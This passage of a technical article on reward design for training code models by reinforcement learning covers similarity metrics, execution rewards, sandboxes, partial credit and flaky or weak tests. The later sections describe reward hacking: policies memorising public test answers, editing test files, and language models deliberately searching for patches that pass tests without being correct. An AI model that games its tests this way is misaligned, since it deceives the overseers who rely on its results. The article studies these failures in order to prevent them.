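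A higher compilation rate doesn't always mean more correct programs. Shojaee and colleagues trained versions of PPOCoder with different rewards and compared them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. This time the compiler term included test results. With the tree match added to that term, the compilation rate was 90.2% and the model solved 18.3% of the problems at the first attempt. With the data-flow match added instead, the compilation rate was 75.4%, but the model solved 21.2%.

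### How closely similarity follows correctness

*Out of the BLEU* gives an example of a wrong answer with a respectable score. The task is to join the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`. The answer `set(['a','b','b'])` doesn't join anything and gets the list wrong, but its BLEU score is 48.09 out of 100. The paper then compares two hypothetical models with an average BLEU of 50. One always writes answers of about this quality, while the other writes a perfect answer half the time and scores zero otherwise. Programmers would much prefer the second model, but with BLEU as the reward, both would earn the same average.

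A single example may not be typical, so several studies have measured how often similarity scores agree with test results or programmers' judgments. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) used Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures order each pair of answers. A tau of 1 means the orders always agree, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Score | HumanEval, Python (tests) | HumanEval, C++ (tests) | MBPP-Eval (tests) | CoNaLa (human grades) |
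|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.361 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.148 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.388 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.256 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.390 | 0.244 | 0.268 | 0.505 |
| chrF | 0.439 | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.507 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.464 | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.577 |

ROUGE-1 counts shared single tokens, chrF compares short runs of characters, and CodeBERTScore is a version of BERTScore that uses embeddings from models of code. The HumanEval answers come from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. MBPP-Eval gives a finer measure of correctness because it has about 24 answers per task from various models and about 100 tests per task. On MBPP-Eval, CodeBLEU had a Kendall's tau of 0.150, which means that, ignoring ties, it put 57.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The tree and data-flow comparisons in CodeBLEU added little to plain BLEU there, and ROUGE-1 did better than either.

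Ghoummaid and colleagues were promoting their own metric, a neural network that compares code with the task description. After training on test results from MBPP-Eval, it reached 0.374. But their poor results for BLEU agree with other work. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which functionally different programs often had higher BLEU scores than equivalent ones.

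*Out of the BLEU* (2022) compared whole models instead of single answers. Programmers graded the output of five models on CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks, from 0 for irrelevant to 4 for solved. The researchers then created artificial models by swapping some of each model's answers for better or worse ones, which brought the total to 81. For every pair of models, they used both the human grades and each metric to conclude either that one model was better or that there was no significant difference. The metric's conclusion differed from the human one for 17.95% of pairs with BLEU, 16.53% with CodeBLEU and 8.49% with chrF. On a second dataset, Python classes for cards in the game Hearthstone, the conclusions differed for 45.1%, 62.5% and 28.3% of pairs, respectively. Those percentages are less informative, because all the models there came from only two originals of similar quality.

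CodeBLEU is much better at detecting large differences between models than small ones, so these results don't necessarily contradict the high correlations that Ren and colleagues found across a few systems. In the CoNaLa comparison, the programmers' grades led to the same verdict as CodeBLEU for all 715 pairs of models whose CodeBLEU scores were significantly different and at least ten points apart. When CodeBLEU showed no significant difference, the grades did show one for 80.9% of the pairs.

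GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even small differences in reward can strongly affect training. A group with CodeBLEU scores between 0.60 and 0.62 can produce advantages as large as one with scores between 0.2 and 0.9. If a difference of 0.02 reflects only the choice of variable names or layout, GRPO will still update the model based on it.

The problem is worse for some kinds of program. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on 115 problems in concurrent Java, where several threads run at once and share data. It checked the answers with Java Pathfinder, which explores the possible orders in which the threads can run, up to a set limit. It found that CodeBLEU did not reliably reflect whether the programs were correct. One likely reason is that a very small change to the code can cause a concurrency bug. For example, leaving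 out the keyword `synchronized` can let two threads overwrite each other's updates, but almost every token and data-flow edge stays the same.

### When an imperfect score still helps

The case for similarity rewards is strongest when every answer fails. *Out of the BLEU* gives the task of removing the `None` values from a dictionary `d`, with two failed attempts:

- `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))`
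- `list(d.values())`

The first attempt has one closing bracket too many and would also drop zeros and empty strings, but a programmer could fix it in seconds. The second doesn't filter anything. Both would score zero on tests, and a parse reward would score the second higher, because the extra bracket makes the first invalid. Only a graded comparison with a good solution could push the policy towards the better attempt.

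For code generation, Masud and colleagues recommend supplementing test results with similarity to make the reward less sparse, provided that similarity stays aligned with the final tests. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several languages, is more cautious. It tracks CodeBLEU during training because the share of problems solved is hard to interpret early on, but never uses CodeBLEU to choose between models. Since CodeBLEU is not part of the reward, the policy has no incentive to exploit the metric's weaknesses.

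A validity reward stops helping once nearly every rollout earns it. In the TransCoder experiment, 0.2% of the Java-to-Python translations had compilation errors after training, but 47.9% were still wrong, and further training on the compiler's result could do very little to correct them.

The limit of a similarity reward is harder to see, because the scores keep varying and can keep rising. One warning sign would be similarity scores that rise while the share of tests passed on separate tasks stays flat or falls. A more direct check would compare the similarity scores of pairs of rollouts for the same task, where one passes the tests and the other fails. If the passing program scores higher in clearly more than half of the pairs, the reward still carries useful information. At 50% it is no better than chance, and below that it favours the wrong programs. The check has to be repeated during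 training, since a score that separates nonsense from a near miss may not separate a near miss from a correct answer. It also needs tests for at least a sample of the tasks.

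## How is the behaviour of a program scored by running it?

An execution reward needs tests instead of a reference solution, so a correct program gets the full reward however it is written. To compute the reward, a script extracts the code from the model's output, a sandbox runs it on the tests, a checker determines which outputs are correct, and a formula turns the results into a single number.

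### Running the code and comparing the outputs

A policy in training can write programs that loop forever, fill the memory or delete files. The training system therefore runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits running time, memory and access to the rest of the machine. A separate operating-system process may be enough for testing a single function. For testing a bug fix in a real project, the sandbox is usually a container, which packages the project with the libraries and language version it needs.

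Even harmless code can halt training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *RLTF* with the published test script for the APPS programming problems. When a generated program caused a segmentation fault (an illegal memory access), Python's error handling could not catch it, and the main program got stuck. They changed the script to run all tests in separate processes, so a crash no longer stopped the main program.

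The comparison depends on the task. In MBPP, a set of short Python problems, each test is an `assert` statement that calls the function and checks the value it returns. In competitive programming, the program reads and prints text, and the grader compares what it prints with the expected output. An exact comparison would reject a correct program for an extra space, or for printing 0.30000000000000004 instead of 0.3, so graders often ignore spacing and allow small numerical differences. A task with several right answers, such as finding any shortest route, needs its own checking program.

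Training and evaluation should also handle these details the same way. DeepCoder is a 14-billion-parameter model for competitive programming that Luo, Tan and colleagues released in 2025. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, one of DeepCoder's two sandboxes copies the evaluation procedure of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark the team used to test the finished model.

### Three ways to turn test results into a reward

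The simplest formula gives 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Another gives the fraction of tests passed. A third gives a fixed score to each kind of outcome. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang et al., Salesforce Research, 2022) used −1 for a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails any test and +1 for one that passes them all.

Suppose a task has ten tests and the policy writes five programs for it. The table gives each program's reward, followed by its GRPO advantage in brackets. (CodeRL itself used a different baseline, but the same formula makes the columns comparable.)

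| Result | All or nothing | Fraction passed | CodeRL's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.08) | −1 (−1.13) |
| Crashes on every test | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−1.08) | −0.6 (−0.54) |
| Passes 4 of 10 tests | 0 (−0.50) | 0.4 (−0.14) | −0.3 (−0.09) |
| Passes 9 of 10 tests | 0 (−0.50) | 0.9 (+1.03) | −0.3 (−0.09) |
| Passes all 10 tests | 1 (+2.00) | 1 (+1.26) | +1 (+1.85) |

When the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the program that passes nine of the ten tests gets almost as large an advantage as the correct one. This is reasonable if the program has a small error in an otherwise sound method, but not if those nine tests are trivial and only the tenth requires a real solution. The other two formulas make only the correct program more likely.

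If the policy doesn't find the correct program, the group contains only the four failures, and the all-or-nothing reward gives every program an advantage of zero. The fraction of tests passed gives an advantage of +1.55 to the program that passes nine tests. CodeRL's grades give +0.87 to both programs that run without crashing, however many tests they pass, so the policy learns to avoid crashes but not to get closer to the right answer. Part of CodeRL's scale is a validity reward, since the step from −1 to −0.6 depends only on whether the code compiles.

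### Why recent projects choose one or the other

DeepSWE, a 2025 coding agent that repairs real software projects, uses an all-or-nothing reward. Together AI, which helped develop it, says this is "to keep things simple". A patch must pass every test in a sample that includes both tests that failed before the repair and tests that already passed. A patch that fixes the bug but makes another test in the sample fail therefore scores 0.

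DeepCoder's reward is also all or nothing, but for a different reason. Analytics Vidhya reports that the team avoided partial credit because it could lead to reward hacking. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the team wanted to prevent shortcuts such as printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. If two of ten tests are public, a program that stores only those two answers earns 0.2 when the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and nothing when it has to pass them all. A program that stores all ten answers would still pass.

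For problems with many tests, DeepCoder uses only the 15 most challenging, judged by the complexity of their inputs. This saves time and makes it harder for a program to pass by handling only the easy cases. However, it can leave out short inputs, such as an empty list, that would expose a bug.

The main argument for partial credit is that it lets the training algorithm compare programs when none is fully correct. Ouyang and colleagues stress that scores need to vary, and they use the share of tests passed. How much a partial score means depends on the tests. If each test covers a separate feature, passing seven out of ten probably means much of the program works. But if every test expects a yes or no answer, a program that always answers yes might get the same score.

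### Finding the part of the program that failed

All three formulas give one number for the whole program, even if a single character caused the failure. Masud and colleagues advise designers to give the most fine-grained feedback that is still reliable, but a test result doesn't identify the tokens responsible for a failure.

Le and colleagues considered scoring unfinished programs by their similarity to the reference, but rejected the idea because similarity correlates poorly with correctness. Instead, they trained a small network, the critic, to read a task and a program and predict which of the four outcomes the program would have. Unlike the critic in PPO, which estimates the expected score, this one predicts a category. It can also make a prediction at each token, and CodeRL uses those predictions to decide how much each token contributes to the update:

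weight of a token = (program's reward − baseline program's reward) × critic's probability of the actual outcome at that token

The baseline is the program that the policy writes when it always takes the most likely next token. Suppose the baseline scores −0.3 for failing a test and a sampled program scores −0.6 for crashing, a difference of −0.3. If the critic assigns a crash probability of 0.9 at one token and 0.2 at another, those tokens get weights of −0.27 and −0.06. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the parts of the program that the critic associates with a crash.

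Le and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter CodeT5 on APPS with up to ten supervised passes, then compared several ways of continuing the training. The figures are now only of historical interest, since the model solved about one problem in fifty.

| Further training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| Supervised only | 1.50% | 2.26% |
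| Test reward, same weight for every token | 1.62% | 2.44% |
| Test reward, weight falling steadily with position | 1.64% | 2.58% |
| Test reward with critic, no baseline | 1.36% | 1.94% |
| Test reward with critic and baseline | 2.20% | 3.10% |

Only the full method did better than stopping after the first stage, and its gain was 0.2 percentage points, or ten of the 5,000 test problems. The comparison is stronger evidence for the critic than for the test reward, which made the model worse when every token had the same weight. But the critic's predictions can be wrong. Le and colleagues found that a critic based on the small version of GPT-2 predicted the outcome correctly a little over 75% of the time.

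When a program crashes, Python's error message usually gives the line where it happened. In RLTF, Liu and colleagues apply an extra penalty of −0.3 to that line. They multiply the penalty by the length of the program divided by the length of the line, so that the total doesn't shrink when the line is short. If the error is on a 10-token line in a 100-token program, each token on the line gets −3. The total is −30, the same as giving −0.3 to all 100 tokens.

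Some errors can't be traced to a single line. If the program runs out of time or calls itself too many times, the penalty applies to the whole program. Wrong indentation or an unclosed triple quotation mark adds no extra penalty, because the cause is too hard to locate. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors by hand, which they note makes the method hard to transfer to other programming languages.

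RLTF combines this penalty with grades like those of CodeRL and with a version of the fraction passed:

fraction-based reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × tests passed ÷ all tests

Liu and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time to supervised training on the same CodeT5 model. These results are also historical.

| Rewards used | Solved at first attempt | Solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
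| None (supervised training) | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| Grades | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| Grades and line penalty | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| Grades, line penalty and fraction | 1.45% | 19.92% |

With each addition, the model solves only two to four more problems out of 5,000 on the first attempt. The improvement is clearer with 1,000 attempts, and in a larger model, the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, whose first-attempt result rose from 1.64% to 2.04%. RLTF also benefited from generating new programs during reinforcement learning, whereas CodeRL learned from programs the model had written beforehand. With the grades alone, using new programs raised the result from 1.29% to 1.37%, as large an increase as the line penalty and the fraction gave combined.

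After RLTF training, fewer of CodeGen's programs crashed, but more ran and gave wrong outputs. Liu and colleagues explain that repairing a crash often leaves a program that still fails a test. The line penalty can't help with such a program, because a wrong answer produces no error message and therefore no line number.

### Letting the model read the test results

In CodeRL and RLTF, error messages affect the score during training, but the policy never receives them as input. In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback, 2024), the model writes a program for a competitive programming problem, and the system runs it on the public tests. If a test fails, the system adds the results and any error messages to the model's input, and the model writes a new version. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this continues until the program passes the public tests or the model reaches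 a limit on attempts.

The reward depends only on whether the final program passes held-out tests. These must be separate from the public tests because the model can read the public tests' expected outputs and could copy them into its program. Training covers the whole sequence of attempts, so a poor first draft can become more likely if it leads to a correct final version. *RLEF* concludes that this training taught models to use the feedback over several turns.

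Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, ran the tests after every small edit. The policy had to repair faulty Python programs that a language model had written for MBPP problems. About 81% of the programs ran but failed their tests, and the rest had syntax errors, undefined names or similar faults. The policy worked in a simple text editor with commands to add, delete or replace a line, replace a word, or exit. After each command, the editor displayed the new code and its test results. The policy had ten turns to repair the program and exit.

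With a test result at every turn, Rainone and colleagues could reward progress along the way. They compared three rewards:

- 1 on the turn when the program first passes all its tests, and 0 on other turns
- the change in the fraction of tests passed since the previous turn
- the same change in the fraction, plus a small bonus if the code moved closer to the reference solution or a penalty if it moved away

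The best training runs all used the all-or-nothing version. The fraction with the similarity term came second, and the fraction alone came last. This is direct evidence against partial credit, but Rainone and colleagues give only the ranking, not the size of the differences.

One of their tasks suggests why rewarding the fraction of tests passed did badly. The function should return whether a triangle is scalene, with all three sides different. The correct outputs for the three tests are true, false and true. Replacing the function with `return True` removes all the logic but passes two tests, so that edit would earn 0.67, and then making the function work would earn only another 0.33. With the all-or-nothing reward, the first edit earns nothing unless it leads to a correct program.

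Earlier edits can still earn credit when only the successful turn is rewarded. Rainone and colleagues score each turn by the sum of its own reward and all later ones, then compare that score with those of the same turn in the other rollouts. If the third edit repairs the program, the reward also counts towards the scores of the first two. The method also subtracts 0.5 for an invalid command, or for failing to exit once the program works.

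| Model | Direct answer | Trained to use the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33.4% | 21.7% |

The figures show how many of the 1,317 test programs each model repaired at the first attempt. The editor helped the two smaller models but made the largest one considerably worse. Rainone and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model could use its existing programming knowledge more effectively when it wrote the whole answer at once. The finding about rewards comes from small models making small edits, so it may not hold for a model that rewrites whole files.

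### Learning from what failed programs did

*CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps an all-or-nothing test reward for writing code but adds a second exercise. When a program fails, the training system records the last value each variable took during the run. The policy later receives the same program and input and must work out those values without running the code. Its reward for this exercise is the fraction of variables it gets right.

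For example, suppose a program should add up the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but its loop contains `total = n` instead of `total = total + n`. When the loop ends, `total` and `n` are both 3. A model that answers 6 for `total` and 3 for `n` earns 0.5, because it gave the intended sum instead of the value the code produces. Jiang and colleagues expected this practice to help with writing code, because a model that can't follow a loop will probably write faulty loops. Ordinary training on test results had improved this ability by only 4%.

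The additional reward is semantic because it comes from running the program, but it measures how well the model predicts the program's behaviour rather than how good the program is.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 27,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. About 40% of the prompts in each batch were prediction exercises.

| Benchmark | Before training | Test reward alone (GRPO) | With prediction exercises |
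|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| LeetCode | 50.6% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.3% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Predicting a function's output | 60.8% | 66.0% | 85.0% |

The largest gain was on the task most like the new exercise, and the gains in writing code were smaller. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference between the last two columns is six problems. Results with other models add to the evidence. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, GRPO left the average of the three coding benchmarks at 30.9%, while the full method raised it to 42.1%. The exercises also helped when Jiang and colleagues replaced GRPO with PPO (from 54.3% to 61.7%) or REINFORCE++ (from 56.2% to 63.3%).

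Results were worse when the exercises used a random mixture of correct and failed programs. The model earned high scores on these exercises, which suggests that they were too easy. Results were also worse when the model had to predict only the program's output instead of all its variables.

### When every rollout fails

The prediction exercises can extract a lesson from a group of programs that all failed. The test reward can't do so if it is all or nothing. If each rollout succeeds with probability p and a group contains G rollouts, then:

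probability that the whole group fails = (1 − p)^G

For a hard task with p = 0.01 and the common group size of 16, the probability that every sample fails is 0.99^16, or about 0.85, and every advantage in such a group is zero. In a batch of 128 such tasks, only about 19 would contribute to the update.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | All 16 fail | All 64 fail | All 256 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
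| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 5% | 44% | 4% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |

Groups in which every rollout passes have the same problem, and at a success rate of 99% they are just as common.

As the table suggests, more rollouts help on tasks with a success rate of around 1%. But generating and testing a group of 256 takes 16 times as much compute as a group of 16. The advantage of a single success in the group also rises from 3.9 to 16.0, so if that program passed by luck, the update pushes the policy strongly in the wrong direction.

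Choosing better tasks takes less compute. A team can sample several answers to each task in advance and drop the tasks that the model always or never solves. *Nemotron-Cascade* did much the same during its mathematics training. Luo and colleagues found that two popular collections, KodCode and LeetCode, were too easy for DeepCoder. The team needs to update the selection as training proceeds, because tasks that were too hard at the start may become useful later, and removing them permanently would limit what the model could learn.

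A curriculum deals with this by starting with easier tasks and adding harder ones as the model improves. Designers can also divide a hard task into easier subtasks. Jiang and colleagues cite StepCoder, a 2024 method that does this for complex programming tasks.

Supervised training beforehand serves a similar purpose, because it raises the success rate from which reinforcement learning starts. Rainone and colleagues took correct programs, damaged them with one to five random changes, and trained the policy to undo the changes one by one. They produced about 35,000 such demonstrations. Their smallest model needed this training because it solved only 1.3% of the repair tasks when answering directly, and at that rate about 95% of its groups of four attempts would have failed entirely.

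### Slow, missing and unreliable test runs

Testing a short function takes little time, but testing a change to a real project takes much longer because the system may have to start a container and run a large test suite. DeepSWE's final training run used 64 tasks per step with eight rollouts each, so every step started 512 containers in parallel.

To save time, the DeepSWE team stopped each test run after five minutes and gave unfinished runs a score of 0. The official evaluation on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, allows 30 minutes. If all 512 runs in a step reached the limit, they would use about 43 hours of container time at five minutes each and 256 hours at 30 minutes each. Under the shorter limit, a correct patch gets the same score as a broken one if its tests take longer than five minutes.

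Training takes a lot of computing even with these savings. According to the project's own report, *DeepSWE*, training on 4,500 tasks took six days on 64 NVIDIA H100 processors, or about 9,200 processor-hours. DeepCoder took two and a half weeks on 32 H100s, or about 13,400 processor-hours. These totals include generating the code as well as testing it. DeepCoder's developers kept the processors busy by generating new programs, computing rewards and updating the model at the same time. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, this reportedly halved the training time.

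Many tasks have no working environment. To test a repair, the system must reconstruct the project as it was when the bug existed, with versions of its libraries that still work together. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says this limits the size of training sets. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, add that unit tests and clear problem descriptions are also obstacles to produce. Their system, Scale-SWE, automates all three jobs with several cooperating AI agents in a sandbox.

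Some tests, called flaky tests, can give different results when run again on the same program. Their results may depend on the time of day, a network connection, random numbers or the order in which threads run. A time limit can have a similar effect, since a program that meets it on an idle machine may exceed it on a busy one.

An all-or-nothing reward makes this noise worse. Suppose a task has 20 tests, and each wrongly fails a correct program 1% of the time. The program passes all 20 with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so it scores 0 in about 18% of runs. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, the program would lose only 1% of its score on average. GRPO then magnifies the error. If all 16 rollouts are correct and one fails because of a flaky test, that program gets an advantage of −3.87, although the group should have produced no update.

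One remedy is to run a known correct solution several times before training and remove any test whose result changes. Luo and colleagues used a simpler check for DeepCoder, keeping only problems whose official solution passed every test. They did this because flawed or missing tests had produced misleading rewards, or none at all, and made training unstable in early experiments. The check can't detect tests that accept wrong solutions as well as the correct one.

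## How can a model pass the tests without solving the task?

A wrong program can pass its tests for two reasons. The tests may be too weak to catch an ordinary mistake, or the policy may have learned to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task, for example by recognising the test inputs or editing the test files. The reward is the same in both cases. Better tests catch ordinary mistakes, but they may not stop a program that tampers with the tests.

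### Overfitting patches in early program repair

Weak tests misled program repair researchers long before anyone trained language models on test results. GenProg, an early repair system, changed faulty programs at random, kept the versions that passed the most tests and changed those again. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the defects.

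Faulty checking scripts explain much of the gap. Some checked only whether a program ended with exit code 0, which normally means it finished without an error, and never checked its output. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches produced the right outputs even on the inputs used to accept them.

Most of the patches that passed worked by removing functionality. Of 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to deleting a line or block, or to inserting a single return or exit statement. Some deleted important checks or opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

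They also added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so the number of tests passed could not guide the search from the faulty program to a complete fix. GenProg may also have been unable to produce the right changes. The better tests removed the false successes but did not make correct patches easier to find. A policy trained with a sparse reward can run into the same difficulty.

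Program repair researchers call any patch that passes the tests "plausible". *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) links the term "overfitting" to benchmarks where the repair tool has access to the tests. "Overfitting" also fits reinforcement learning, because the tests determine the policy's updates even if the policy has no access to them.

### How often tests accept wrong programs

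For training, the key figure is the share of rewarded programs that deserve their reward:

precision = correct programs that pass ÷ all programs that pass

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) measures the precision of tests for programming contest problems, meaning the share of passing programs that are correct. It judges correctness by official tests or the contest site's own verdict. The paper reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, the collection used to train CodeRL and RLTF, are wrong. In CodeContests, another large collection, 46% of the passing programs give correct answers but are too slow for the human-written tests.

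A slow program can pass because random inputs are often easy. In one example, the task is to compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. The obvious method walks from each node to the root separately. This takes roughly a million steps on a random tree with 100,000 nodes, because the tree is shallow, but about five billion if the nodes form a single chain. A test suite without a long chain therefore can't distinguish the slow method from a fast one.

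The next table shows the precision of two test suites, TACO and HardTests. A language model wrote TACO's test inputs directly. For HardTests, He et al. had a model write programs that generate inputs, including some designed to make typical wrong solutions fail.

| Author of the programs | TACO, all levels | HardTests, all levels | TACO, hard problems | HardTests, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
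| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 79.2% | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 81.5% | 34.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% | 82.4% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 62.2% | 64.2% |

On hard problems, more than 80% of the smallest model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. HardTests did better than TACO on programs from all three models, but not on human-written programs when averaged over all difficulty levels. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers more often write code that is correct but too slow for the larger inputs in HardTests.

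Precision also depends on how often the policy writes correct programs. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's programs are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, then out of 10,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones pass, and precision falls to 17%. Because GRPO gives rare passes extra weight, its largest updates on the hardest tasks may well reinforce wrong programs.

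Tests for real software have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers reviewed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* introduced PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a generated patch and the human fix behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports PatchDiff's results on 877 plausible (test-passing) patches that three systems generated for these tasks. Running all the available developer tests exposed 68 of these patches (8%) as wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260 (30%), including 215 that the developer tests had missed.

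Different behaviour isn't always wrong. When the researchers checked 77 of the flagged patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Sometimes the intended result for an input was unclear, or the human fix had changed some behaviour by accident.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used language models to search for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the human fix. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. A test suite that is adequate for one policy may therefore be inadequate for a stronger successor. Both models were trying to break the tests, and a policy that is trying to fix the bug would probably find fewer gaps.

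*SWE-ABS* (2026) divides the gaps in tests into two kinds. In a coverage gap, the tests never run some of the code that the patch affects, such as a branch for empty lists, so more inputs are needed. In a semantic blind spot, the tests run the code but check too little, perhaps only that the function returns a list and not what the list contains. Fixing this requires stricter checks on the outputs.

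### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1.72 million programs by human contestants, already labelled correct or incorrect, against the tests in CodeContests. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Even a very good policy would rarely earn a reward on these problems.

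One cause was invalid input. CodeContests included many tests made by altering existing ones, and only 67.1% of the altered tests obeyed the rules of their problem. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do a set of tasks when some must come before others. If an altered input makes two tasks depend on each other, no such order exists and the expected output is meaningless. The other main cause was that many problems have several right answers, but the tests accepted only one.

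OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found similar errors in tests of real software. The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that uses another name fails.
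- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. The flaws include overly strict tests, missing requirements, and tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose the last of these as the main flaw in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated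 review. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had already reached 80.3%, so if 30% are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Both are benchmarks, not training sets, but many training tasks also take their tests from the history of public projects. OpenAI notes that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. Used as rewards, strict tests would favour memorisation over skill. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't specified in the description. GPT-5.2 passed because it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. If one rollout in 16 used a memorised name like this and the rest fixed the bug in another way, GRPO would reward that rollout and penalise 15 working solutions.

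### Do better tests train better models?

Several teams have trained the same model with weaker and stronger tests.

| Comparison | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| HardTests, Qwen3-4B, one attempt | 36.95% | 39.42% |
| HardTests, Qwen3-4B, ten attempts | 57.14% | 64.76% |
| CodeContests+, Qwen2.5-32B, easy problems | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| CodeContests+, Qwen2.5-32B, medium problems | 78.6% | 81.2% |
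| CodeContests+, Qwen2.5-32B, hard problems | 32.9% | 34.0% |

He and colleagues trained on about 5,000 problems that had both TACO and HardTests tests. Before training, the model solved 38.48% of the 105 evaluation problems at the first attempt, so training with TACO's tests made it slightly worse. Training with HardTests improved it by less than one percentage point, or about one problem. With ten attempts per problem, it solved nine more problems than before training. Wang and colleagues found gains at every level of difficulty, but their new tests both caught more wrong programs and rejected fewer correct ones, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching wrong programs.

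*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a way to choose tests by how well they expose different faulty programs. Generating new tests and selecting a varied set each improved Qwen3-32B by about 1.5% on LiveCodeBench, and doing both improved it more.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) has the cleanest comparison for software repair. It strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests were too easy to pass, changing nothing else about the tasks, then trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests scored higher at every step compared. It scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps. The model with the new tests also took longer to master its training tasks, as one would expect if some successes under the old tests were false.

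*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that strengthening the tests made little difference to the trained policy. Its researchers added tests to 143 of 512 tasks, and the new tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the old ones. But a policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 percentage points more often than one trained without them in one run, and 1.8 points more often in another. The share of false successes under the old tests stayed at about 19% throughout training, so the policy learned neither to exploit the gaps in the tests nor to avoid them.

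The two results may not conflict. The second study changed only about a quarter of its tasks, and in a sample its new tests caught only 25% of the wrong patches that had passed. It also notes that *Arctic-SWE* relies on single runs. The second study's final evaluation used the benchmarks' original tests, which also accept wrong patches, so it could not have detected a drop in such patches.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

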